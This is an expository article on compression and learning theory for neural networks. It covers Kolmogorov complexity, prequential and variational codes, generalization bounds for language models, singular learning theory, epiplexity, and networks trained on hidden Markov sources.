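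For a source with no randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on the predictor's total error. The error at each step is one minus the probability the predictor gives the correct symbol, and the sum of these errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most K × ln 2. If a 500-bit program prints the sequence, the sum is at most 347, so there are at most 693 steps at which the predictor gives the correct symbol less than a 50% chance. The bound doesn't limit when those steps occur. For random sources, it also applies to an expected total, so the later losses are small for most sequences but not for all, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out.

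The guarantee has two well-known weaknesses. No computer can run the predictor, and K depends on the programming language. An interpreter lets one general-purpose language run programs written in another, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the interpreter. This difference is negligible for infinite data but can be decisive for a finite data set. Someone could design a language in which a single instruction stands for a particular source, which would give that source a tiny K. The theorem holds for such languages too, and it gives no reason to prefer a sensible one.

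### Sutskever's argument

In 2023 Sutskever used Kolmogorov complexity to explain why training on unlabelled text should help with other tasks. He presented the argument at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* contains a transcript. He began with learning from labelled examples, where a short proof shows that if the training error is low and the model has fewer degrees of freedom than there are training examples, the error on new examples from the same distribution will also be low. Learning from unlabelled data has no such guarantee, because we train on one objective and care about another.

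Sutskever proposed imagining two files, X with the unlabelled data and Y with the task we care about. A good enough compressor, run on the two files joined together, will use patterns in X to shorten Y. The result should therefore be no longer than the two files compressed separately, and the saving measures the structure they share. In a small example from Hurwitz and colleagues, the strings "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each but to 5 bytes together, a saving of 3. The strings "ababa" and "abcefg" compress to 4 and 5 bytes separately and to 8 together, a saving of 1.

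He then asked how much help from X a learner might miss, and called this its regret. A learner with low regret has extracted nearly everything X offers, even if X offers nothing. The shortest program has the lowest regret. Because a program can contain any other compressor and run it, the shortest one is at most as long as that compressor's output plus the code needed to implement the compressor. Sutskever acknowledged that nobody can compute the shortest program. But a large neural network is a kind of small computer, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts its weights to reduce the loss. He described this as a search over programs, which makes the trained network a miniature version of the ideal compressor. As evidence, he noted that new network designs rarely beat old ones, presumably because the old design can already simulate the new one. The big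 exception was the move from recurrent networks to transformers, since a recurrent network has to fit all its earlier input into a small hidden state.

The argument is weak where it moves from the ideal compressor, which considers every program, to SGD, which follows the slope of the loss from one random starting point. No theorem limits how much longer the program SGD finds can be than the shortest one, and Sutskever himself called it a miracle that the search works.

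Another problem is that compressing the joined files may not lead to good predictions of Y when computation is limited, although it does when computation is unlimited. If X is a pseudorandom string and Y is its seed, X contains all the information in Y, but no efficient predictor can extract it. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that, in practice, language models compress text well but give unpredictable results when used to measure the similarity of two texts by joint compression, probably because the joined texts look unlike anything in the training data.

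Description length again depends on the choice of language, because the network's architecture now determines which programs are short. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal description-length codes exist for transformer encoders, so the architecture is no obstacle in principle. The proof leaves open whether training finds the networks to which these codes assign short descriptions.

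### Fitting a large network into a short description

A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to write down. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp showed how to shorten this description in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added noise to the weights during training. If a weight can vary over a wide range without harming the predictions, it can be sent less precisely, in fewer bits.

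Suppose a sender and receiver agree that a weight takes one of 1,024 values, all equally likely in advance. Sending the exact value takes 10 bits. If any of 64 neighbouring values would do, the sender can use the choice among them to carry 6 bits of some other message. The receiver decodes the data, works out which 64 values were acceptable and recovers the 6 bits, so the weight itself has taken only 4 bits. Researchers call this the bits-back argument. In general, the net number of bits needed to send the weights is the KL divergence between the noisy weights' distribution and the prior, which is the distribution agreed in advance. A weight that the data don't constrain at all keeps its prior distribution and adds no bits.

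This scheme is called a variational code. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared it with other codes on two standard sets of labelled images: 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The sender transmits only the labels, since the receiver already has the images. All lengths are in thousands of bits and include the model. The two figures for explicitly stored weights leave out the labels, so the true totals are higher.

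| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, all labels equally likely | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

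(For the variational code on MNIST, the paper's text gives 24.1 instead of 22.2, with an accuracy of 95.5%.)

The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per MNIST label, compared with 3.32 for guessing. The variational code is far longer than the prequential code, which surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training minimises exactly this kind of code length. They suspect that the simple noise distributions used in that training describe the set of good weights badly, but they couldn't determine the cause. Under classical assumptions, which deep networks violate, the main codes should have nearly the same length for large data sets.

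Poor early predictions lengthen even the prequential code. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted labels better than chance after about 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 before its total code was shorter than the one random guessing would give. Switching between models as the data accumulate shortens the code further.

Code lengths can also show when a network has fitted its training data without learning a pattern that generalises. A network can reach 100% training accuracy on completely random labels, but those labels are almost impossible to compress because there are too few short messages to cover all the possible label sequences. Any given code has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 21 bits. When Blier and Ollivier used the variational method to train a network on random MNIST labels, the code length settled at the length achieved by guessing, and the weights contained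 no information. With the true labels, information in the weights made up about half of the code length.

The prequential code doesn't include the weights, but we can use it to estimate how much information they contain. Its total length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who starts with an untrained model. Subtracting the number needed for a receiver who already has the final model leaves the information gained in training. On a graph of loss against the amount of data, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses as the description length of the final model. For the bent coin, the prequential code took about 474 bits and the code with the known bias took 469, so the learned bias accounts for about 5 bits.

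### Guarantees for new text

A short description leads to a guarantee about new data through a counting argument. Suppose a model makes many errors in general but few on the training set. That takes luck, and the chance of it falls exponentially with the number of independent training examples. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ models with descriptions of up to k bits, so when the examples greatly outnumber the bits, it is unlikely that even one of these models gets so lucky. A standard form of the result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

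loss on new data ≤ training loss + Δ × √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where m is the number of independent examples and Δ the range of possible losses. With 10 million documents and a model of 100,000 bits, the error rate on new documents can exceed the training error by at most about 6 percentage points. With 124 million weights at 16 bits each, the same formula allows an excess of 830 percentage points, which says nothing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous: it is no better than the loss of random guessing.

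The formula doesn't depend on how the model was trained. It requires only that the documents are independent samples and that researchers choose the code for models before seeing the data. It therefore applies to real networks, provided someone can find a short enough description of them.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, proved the first generalization bounds for language models that are better than random guessing. They started from random weights, which a short seed can reproduce, and trained only a short list of numbers that a fixed random procedure expands into changes to the network. They also mixed a little uniform probability into every prediction, because the formula for the bound only works for a loss with an upper limit, and log-loss has none. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound guaranteed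 a log-loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

Compression made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out documents was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same architecture with ordinary training reached a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous. The result for the compressed model proves that a language model can learn regularities that carry over to new documents, but that model is too poor for practical use.

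Counting tokens instead of documents gives far more examples. Tokens aren't independent, but the difference between a token's loss and the loss expected from its context averages zero given everything that came before, so the mathematics of martingales allows a similar bound. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) applies this bound to ordinary pretrained models after rounding their weights to a few bits (quantisation). For Llama 2 at 2 bits per weight, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, the guaranteed losses were 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion. Random guessing gives 14.97. The bound gets worse as the models grow, even though these models write good text.

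The guarantee also covers less than its name suggests, because it doesn't extend to new contexts. It applies to the contexts in the sampled text, with the next token drawn again from the true distribution. This tests more than memory where many continuations are possible, as at the start of a sentence. To check that the bound reflects more than word frequencies, Lotfi and Kuang's team also computed it for simple tables of short token sequences. The best table had a bound of 10.5 bits, while a quantised GPT-2 with a context of 1,024 tokens had 7.6.

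### Compute-optimal models

For a fixed amount of training compute, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. At that ratio, 16-bit weights take up 0.8 bits per training token, and 4-bit weights take up 0.2. So although Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights are much larger than the gigabyte of Wikipedia used in the compression test, they add modestly to the length of the description of its training data.

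Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used this ratio in a sharper token-level bound. They define the complexity C as the bits of the model per training token, converted to nats. In the older bound the main penalty grows with √C, and in theirs with C, which is much smaller when C is small. With 3 bits per weight, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and C of about 1/9, the gap between training loss and expected loss has four parts:

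| Source of the allowance | Nats per token | With larger models, at fixed bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 | Constant |
| Limiting the worst-case loss | 0.47 | Constant |
| Rounding the weights | 0.10 | Falls |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 | Falls |

The total is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, far below the 11 nats of random guessing. That is a perplexity of 45, though, compared with 7.4 on the training data. The actual gap is close to zero when a model sees each text only once or a few times, so the bound is still very loose. Like the 2024 bound, it applies to a rounded and smoothed copy of the model and to the contexts of the training text.

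Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with many saved training checkpoints. The bound improved with model size, but at fixed precision its two largest terms don't change. They can shrink only if the information in the model grows more slowly than the number of parameters, and the area under the learning curve suggests that it does. Their fit gives about 600,000 × √N bits for N parameters. For a billion parameters this is 19 bits per parameter, which is worse than storing each weight at 4 bits. But the estimate per parameter falls as models grow, and reaches 4 bits at about 20 billion parameters, beyond the largest model in the fit.

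If the trend continues, the guaranteed gap shrinks towards zero with scale. This argument is less secure than the theorem because it relies on an empirical scaling law and estimates the information in the model by subtracting one upper bound from another, which need not give an upper bound. Finzi and colleagues point out that the learning curve shows that a model is simple but doesn't explain why.

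### Free energy and the complexity of a solution

Every stored bit loosens the bounds, whether or not the network uses it. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, assigns each solution its own complexity, the learning coefficient λ. It measures how precisely the weights have to be set.

If a model has two weights and its loss rises in every direction from its lowest point, as in a bowl, the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum is an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε. If one weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the ellipse's area a hundredfold and the strip's width tenfold, so locating a point inside takes 6.6 more bits for the ellipse and 3.3 more for the strip. In general, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, where λ is 1 for the ellipse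 and 1/2 for the strip. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in neural networks, because many changes to their weights barely affect the output.

With n training samples, a tolerance of about 1/n is precise enough, since further digits would take more bits than they save. Specifying the weights therefore takes about λ log n. Adding the cost of the data gives the free energy,

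F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per sample and the logarithm is natural. The free energy is the length of a Bayesian code, which encodes the data with the average prediction of all possible weight settings.

The two terms grow at different rates, so the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a λ of 10 and solution B has a λ of 15, but A's loss is 0.00001 higher. The loss they share cancels out when we compare them.

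| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 + 138 = 148 | 207 | A |
| 10 million | 100 + 161 = 261 | 242 | B |

A Bayesian learner weights solutions in proportion to e⁻ᶠ. At a million samples it favours A by a factor of more than 10²⁵, and at 10 million it favours B by a factor of about 270 million, with the change at about 8 million. More data can thus make a learner switch from a simple solution to a complex one that is only slightly more accurate.

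In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by only λ log n plus smaller terms. They assume independent samples and a source that the network can represent exactly. For language, they treat each full context window as one sample and admit that assuming independence is a severe weakness. The theorem establishes that a short code exists, but the switch from A to B assumes a Bayesian learner. SGD keeps one set of weights and may stay near A long after B becomes the better solution under the formula. Experiments on small networks have shown SGD trading complexity for lower loss in a similar way, but Urdshals and colleagues describe these as empirical results without a mature theory. The same gap between Bayesian theory and SGD affects arguments that short descriptions favour particular goals.

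They also tested whether λ predicts how far a trained model can be compressed. For Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more rounding levels. Over long stretches of training the relation was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98, although the fits leave out some checkpoints. When they simplified the weight matrices instead, the relation mostly held but flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads at random gave results too irregular to compare.

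The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimated λ and the required precision both rise during training, and any two quantities that do so would show some correlation. The theory also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits use the number itself, and the two are hard to tell apart over a limited range.

The estimates of λ are clearly too low in absolute terms, in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. By the theory's own formula, a λ of 500 for a billion weights would mean less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while working models use two to four bits. Urdshals and colleagues therefore rely only on comparisons between checkpoints of the same model.

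### How many bits a parameter stores

Another approach is to fill a network with data until it can store no more. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences. Such sequences contain no regularities, so any reduction in code length must come from memorisation. As the data sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

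On real text, the networks behaved differently once this capacity was full. Morris and colleagues separated the information a model stores about particular training texts from the information it stores about text in general. The information about particular texts increased with the size of the data set until the model reached its capacity, then decreased as the model began to generalise.

For a large model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter works out to roughly 0.18 bits per token. Training lowers the loss from about 15.6 bits per token to about 2.9, a saving of nearly 13. Storing the tokens separately could account for only a little over 1% of that, so almost all of the saving must come from patterns that many tokens share. Some of these patterns are as shallow as word frequencies, and the calculation can't separate them from deeper ones.

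It doesn't rule out memorised passages either. If general patterns leave 2.9 bits per token unexplained, a network that used all its capacity for memorisation could still store about 6% of its training tokens exactly.

Shared patterns also survive compression better than stored facts. Lotfi and Kuang's team trained GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences of the same integers. As the team rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones.

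Networks can become simpler as they learn. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new ones. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tracked the compressed size of such networks during training. The size rose while the networks memorised. In networks trained with regularisation, which penalises complexity, it fell again as they began to generalise. Without regularisation it stayed high, and the networks never generalised, although they had learned the training examples.

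## What a learner with limited computation can extract from data

The number of bits a network stores depends on its training data as well as its size. If the data are all zeros, there is almost nothing to store. The same is true of coin tosses, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. The network stores far more from text. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity don't reflect this, since both are highest for the coin tosses. Both also ignore how long it takes to find or use a pattern. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace three paradoxes about learning to this omission and propose a measure that accounts for computing time.

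### Three paradoxes

In classical theory, computation can't create information. If a fixed rule turns X into Y, the entropy of Y is at most that of X, and the Kolmogorov complexity can grow by little more than the length of the rule. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, which fit into a few hundred bytes. By the classical measures it learned next to nothing, yet it ended up with a network of tens of millions of parameters that plays better than any human.

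Language models reach a lower loss on English text read forwards than on the same text read backwards. Classical theory also implies that the order of data should make no difference, because the entropy of a pair is the same whichever part comes first: H(X) + H(Y given X) = H(Y) + H(X given Y).

The third paradox starts from the fact that no model can have a lower expected log-loss than the source's own probabilities. This seems to imply that a model has nothing to learn beyond the program that generated its data, and that it can learn only simple things from data generated by a simple program.

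The classical statements hold for an observer with unlimited time. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end of the game, so for such an observer the best strategy contains little information. AlphaZero has to choose its moves in far less time, and its millions of parameters make up for the search it can't do.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

The new definitions add a time limit to the minimum description length principle. Let X be a complete data set of n bits, treated as random, and let T be the number of steps allowed. The candidates are all programs P that can calculate the probability of any such data set, and also generate random ones, within T steps. The best of them, P\*, has the smallest value of

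|P| + the average of −log₂ P(X),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), is the length of P\*. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average code length of the data under P\*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer can extract in the time allowed, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

For n fair coin tosses, the best program is very short and gives every sequence the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero and time-bounded entropy is about n bits. For a simple repeating pattern, both are small.

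A time limit changes how much information an observer finds in the output of a pseudorandom generator. If the generator expands a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 1,000 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly higher. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is nearly constant. For this observer, a deterministic program has therefore created information in the form of about 999,000 bits of noise.

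The theoretical results are much weaker for data with a lot of structure. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is only about 20 for a million bits. They acknowledge that this bound is very modest, so the case that real data contain a lot of structure depends on measurement.

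### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers use neural networks instead. They train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and look for the shortest total description within a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and encoding the data afterwards takes about 2.

A simple estimate of how many bits the chosen network contains is again the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays at 3. The area is a triangle of ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, so the network has learned about a million bits of structure. Training on another nine million tokens adds 27 million bits to the prequential code but nothing to this area. The time-bounded entropy of the full ten million tokens is 30 million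 bits.

On pure noise, the loss never falls, so the area between the loss curve and its final value is zero. A trivial pattern also produces a small area. If the loss falls linearly from 5 bits per token to 0 over a thousand tokens, the area is 2,500 bits.

This estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, as in the work on compute-optimal models, so it may be too high or too low. The subtraction also relies on a rule about joint descriptions that fails when computation time is limited. Even if the estimate is about right, it implies only that some program of that length produces the network, and this program might take far longer to run than the budget allows.

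### Sending a student instead of a data set

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a code that avoids both problems. It uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real data and a student that trains only on samples it generated. The sender and receiver share copies of the student and a random seed, so both can produce the same numbered list of candidate batches. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks a candidate using a rule that favours batches to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. The rule is set so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender transmits the candidate's number, and both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

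The number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, plus a small overhead. The length of the student's code is therefore roughly the sum of these divergences over training:

|P| ≈ Σ KL(teacher at step t ‖ student at step t).

Suppose the teacher gives heads a probability of 90% and the student still gives it 50%. Sending one particular series of tosses takes 1 bit per toss. If any typical series from the teacher will do, sending one in large batches takes only 0.531 bits per toss, which is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions. Once the student has learned the 90% probability, sending more tosses this way takes almost no bits, while a prequential code still uses 0.469 bits per toss.

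The receiver doesn't need the teacher and can rebuild the student in about the time of an ordinary training run. The sender needs much more computation, because it must search about 2ᵏ candidates for a divergence of k bits. In practice, researchers calculate the code length without sending anything. The code describes the student rather than the teacher, and it only gets longer, even if the student forgets some of what it learned.

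Finzi and colleagues compared this code with the area under the loss curve on cellular automata, induction problems and natural data. The area was typically several times larger, but the two usually ranked the data sets in a similar order. The researchers recommend the area for rough rankings, particularly when the training run is already complete.

The student's code also strengthens the case that larger models generalise better. The 2025 work on compute-optimal models used the area under the loss curve to argue that the upper bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks with scale. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with a valid code. Apart from the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell steadily as models grew, and larger models needed fewer bits in total to reach a given loss. Their bound is tighter than one based on storing weights at 4 bits each,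 even assuming that rounding the weights does not increase the loss. The claim that the gap eventually vanishes is still an extrapolation.

### Structure from an eight-bit rule

Cellular automata provide a clean test of whether computation can create structure. Finzi and colleagues used a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. The researchers trained transformers to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later.

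| Rule | New value of each cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rules 15, 30 and 54, the first row completely determines the last, so Shannon's entropy of the last row given the first is zero. Rule 15 is easy to learn because 48 flips cancel out and leave the original row shifted by 48 cells. The networks made no progress on rule 30, while on rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly with more computation. The three programs are equally short and take equally long to run, but rule 15 generates a simple pattern, rule 30 generates apparent noise, and only rule 54 gives a network much to learn.

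Chaotic systems can produce both noise and structure. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection in which small errors grow exponentially. The model had to predict the system's state so far ahead that errors would have grown by a factor of about 10¹³, and knowing the starting point made almost no difference to the loss. The model still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system's states end up, a shape that is hard to guess from the equations.

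### The same chess games in two orders

To test whether order matters, the researchers trained transformers on about five billion characters of online chess games, each recorded as its moves and final position. In one version the moves came first, and the model could work out the position by tracking the pieces. In the other the position came first, and the model had to predict moves that would lead to it.

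When the position came first, the games had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning they were harder to predict but the networks learned more from them. The difference disappeared in runs with little computation, perhaps because small networks learn only surface patterns that don't depend on the order.

The team then trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles. The other task was to judge which side was ahead and by how much, choosing from nine possible answers based on a chess engine's evaluation. The position-first model was much more accurate on this task, even though its loss was worse in the original training.

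The lower loss clearly didn't go with better transfer here, but the position-first model's advantage may come from the similarity between its training format and the evaluation task rather than from the amount of structure. In the evaluation, the model is given a position and has to judge it. A position-first model has already learned to use positions to predict what follows, while a moves-first model has only had to write them at the end. One win and one tie aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

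### Predicting what the generator never computed

In a 2019 talk, Sutskever gave the example of a murder mystery that finally names the culprit. To predict the name, he argued, a model must have worked out from the clues who did it. The author didn't have to solve the mystery, because an author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict them.

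Finzi and colleagues built small versions of this situation. A generator draws a random row of 32 cells, applies rule 30 four times to get a second row, and outputs both rows with h cells of the first hidden, where h is between 0 and 5. The generator has access to the hidden cells, but a predictor has to infer them from the part of the second row it has already read.

The networks' total loss on the second row settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, so after accumulating h bits of loss they predicted the remaining cells almost perfectly. The computation needed to reach this loss grew exponentially with h. The researchers consider this consistent with testing all 2ʰ possible values of the hidden cells and ruling out those that don't fit. Epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells.

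A second experiment used sequences of eight symbols, where the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. Each sequence had its own random table of these probabilities, and the researchers hid the entries for some symbols. A good predictor looks up the visible entries and estimates the hidden ones by counting what has followed each symbol so far. The networks' final loss matched that of a predictor using both methods. Epiplexity was higher when the networks could see part of the table than when they could see all or none of it. The program that generated the data never estimates anything from counts, so the networks had learned a method that the program didn't contain.

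These results refute the idea that a model can learn only what the generator of its data does. Finzi and colleagues also conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generator, even if the predictor has more time.

The argument describes what a nearly perfect predictor must do, but a network can fall short of that. With 48 steps of rule 30, networks learned nothing, and Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect a language model to factor large numbers. A model might also predict a murderer's name fairly well from the conventions of the genre, without following the clues. Making inferences that a text's writers never made can lower a model's loss, but a low average loss doesn't show which of these inferences the model has learned to make.

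### When more computation reveals less structure

More computation usually lets a network extract more structure, but it can also reveal that the data were simple. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54. Some predicted the final row directly. Others, which the researchers call looped models, wrote out the row after every four steps, which made each prediction easier but required predicting 16 times as many cells. The code lengths and computing budgets included these extra rows.

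With little computation, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget increased. Beyond a certain budget, the looped models suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because the looped models had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes few bits to describe. The direct models didn't have enough computation to run every step and probably relied on learning more and more about gliders, patterns that move along the row and collide.

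Epiplexity therefore depends on both the data and the observer. The researchers expect that, at any realistic computing budget, an observer with more computation will find more structure in real data. A physics simulation might in principle describe the world's data with a much shorter program, but nobody could run it.

### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues used the teacher-student code to compare five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small computer-generated greyscale images, with each character or pixel counted as a token. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it, such as the exact brightness of each pixel, was random to the networks. Qiu and colleagues also found more structure in text than in images, and little in random or repeating strings.

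For larger data sets, the researchers used published scaling laws, which predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. If computation is plentiful, the area under the loss curve for a data set of D tokens approaches

β / (1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ describe how the loss falls with more data. A slower, longer decline gives a larger area. With the constants they list for text, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, and 2.7 trillion bits of time-bounded entropy. For a trillion tokens of images at 32 × 32 pixels, the formula gives about 5 billion bits of structure.

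Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models trained on text are useful for so many other tasks, while models trained on images are not. However, the image figure depends heavily on how the images are converted into tokens. When each token stands for a learned visual pattern instead of a raw pixel value, the same formula gives about 14 billion bits. The figure for text is still higher, but the comparison partly reflects how the data are formatted.

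### Choosing training data by epiplexity

If two models predict a given data set equally well, the shorter one is preferable. But when choosing between data sets, the aim may be to find data that require the model to learn as much as possible. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

Separate models were trained on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a common collection of training text. Models trained on parts with higher epiplexity did better on seven standard tests (a correlation of 0.88). But five data points are very few, and collections such as web pages, computer code and medical papers differ in many other ways that could affect the scores.

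Their selection method, EpiSelect, repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each source of text. From these curves it estimates how much epiplexity another token from each source would add, and samples more from the sources with the highest estimates. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests after 15 billion training tokens. ADO, an earlier selection method, favours sources whose loss is falling quickly.

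| Selection method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by size of source | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied at the smaller size. At the larger size, EpiSelect leads by half a point, which is more than the variation between the three training runs of each method.

This work also weakens earlier evidence. Finzi and colleagues had calculated that ADO raised epiplexity when choosing data from the Pile, although it wasn't designed to, and found that the resulting models did better on other tasks. Su and colleagues found that training on the Pile's web pages alone beat ADO, and that the success of different selection methods depended on how they sampled from those pages. They switched to a more balanced collection for the comparison in the table.

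Their other method, EpiGen, trains one copy of GPT-2 to write training text for another. After the learner trains on a new batch, the generator gets a reward equal to the drop in the learner's loss on all the text generated so far. Simpler rewards failed. When the generator was rewarded for predictable text, it repeated itself, and 47% of its four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in real text. When the reward was based only on the newest batch, the generator drifted towards noise. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that models can keep improving on data they generate themselves only if the data are neither too simple nor too hard for them at the time.

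After further training on seven language tasks, EpiGen's learner averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But training the learner on text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 also raised the score, to 76.0, so the epiplexity reward accounts for at most 0.7 points. Su and colleagues call the differences between the generators small compared with the variation between runs. The learner also became worse at predicting real web text, and the method didn't help when both networks started from random weights. Any benefit seems to come from what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

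### Structure and usefulness

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task. Much of what a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) illustrate a related problem in *Compositional Objectives*, where they train image networks using other researchers' approximation of epiplexity. The approximation rewards a network for spreading information evenly across its outputs. They prove that two networks can score the same even when a simple classifier sorts the images perfectly using one network's outputs and no better than chance using the other's. In their experiments, the networks whose outputs were easiest to predict were mostly not the best at classification. This criticism applies to the approximation, not to the original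 definition, but it shows what can go wrong when training maximises the amount of information without specifying which information matters.

The original measure also doesn't distinguish general rules from arbitrary facts. Suppose a network trains on entries from a directory of 1,000 names, each with a random ten-digit telephone number. A number takes 33 bits to encode until the network has memorised it and almost none afterwards. The area under the loss curve is therefore at least 33,000 bits, although the numbers are useless for any other task. If every name appears only once, the network can't benefit from memorising its number, and the numbers add nothing to the area.

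## Networks trained on data whose structure is known

Sutskever claims that a model which predicts well has understood what produced the data. Counting the bits a network has learned can't test this claim. Since nobody can write down the process that produces English, researchers invent simple sources and calculate what an ideal predictor of each one has to keep track of. They then look for that information in networks trained on the source's output.

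### Hidden states and belief states

Many of these experiments use hidden Markov sources. Such a source is always in one of a few internal states. At each step it emits a symbol and then changes state or stays, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so it can at most assign a probability to each state. The belief state is the set of these probabilities given all the symbols so far.

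Suppose a source has two states and never leaves the one it starts in. The first state emits 0 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees a 0. Multiplying each belief by the probability of a 0 in that state gives 0.45 and 0.10. Dividing both by their sum, 0.55, makes them add up to 1 and gives a belief of 0.82 in the first state. Another 0 would raise it to 0.95, while a 1 would lower it to 0.36.

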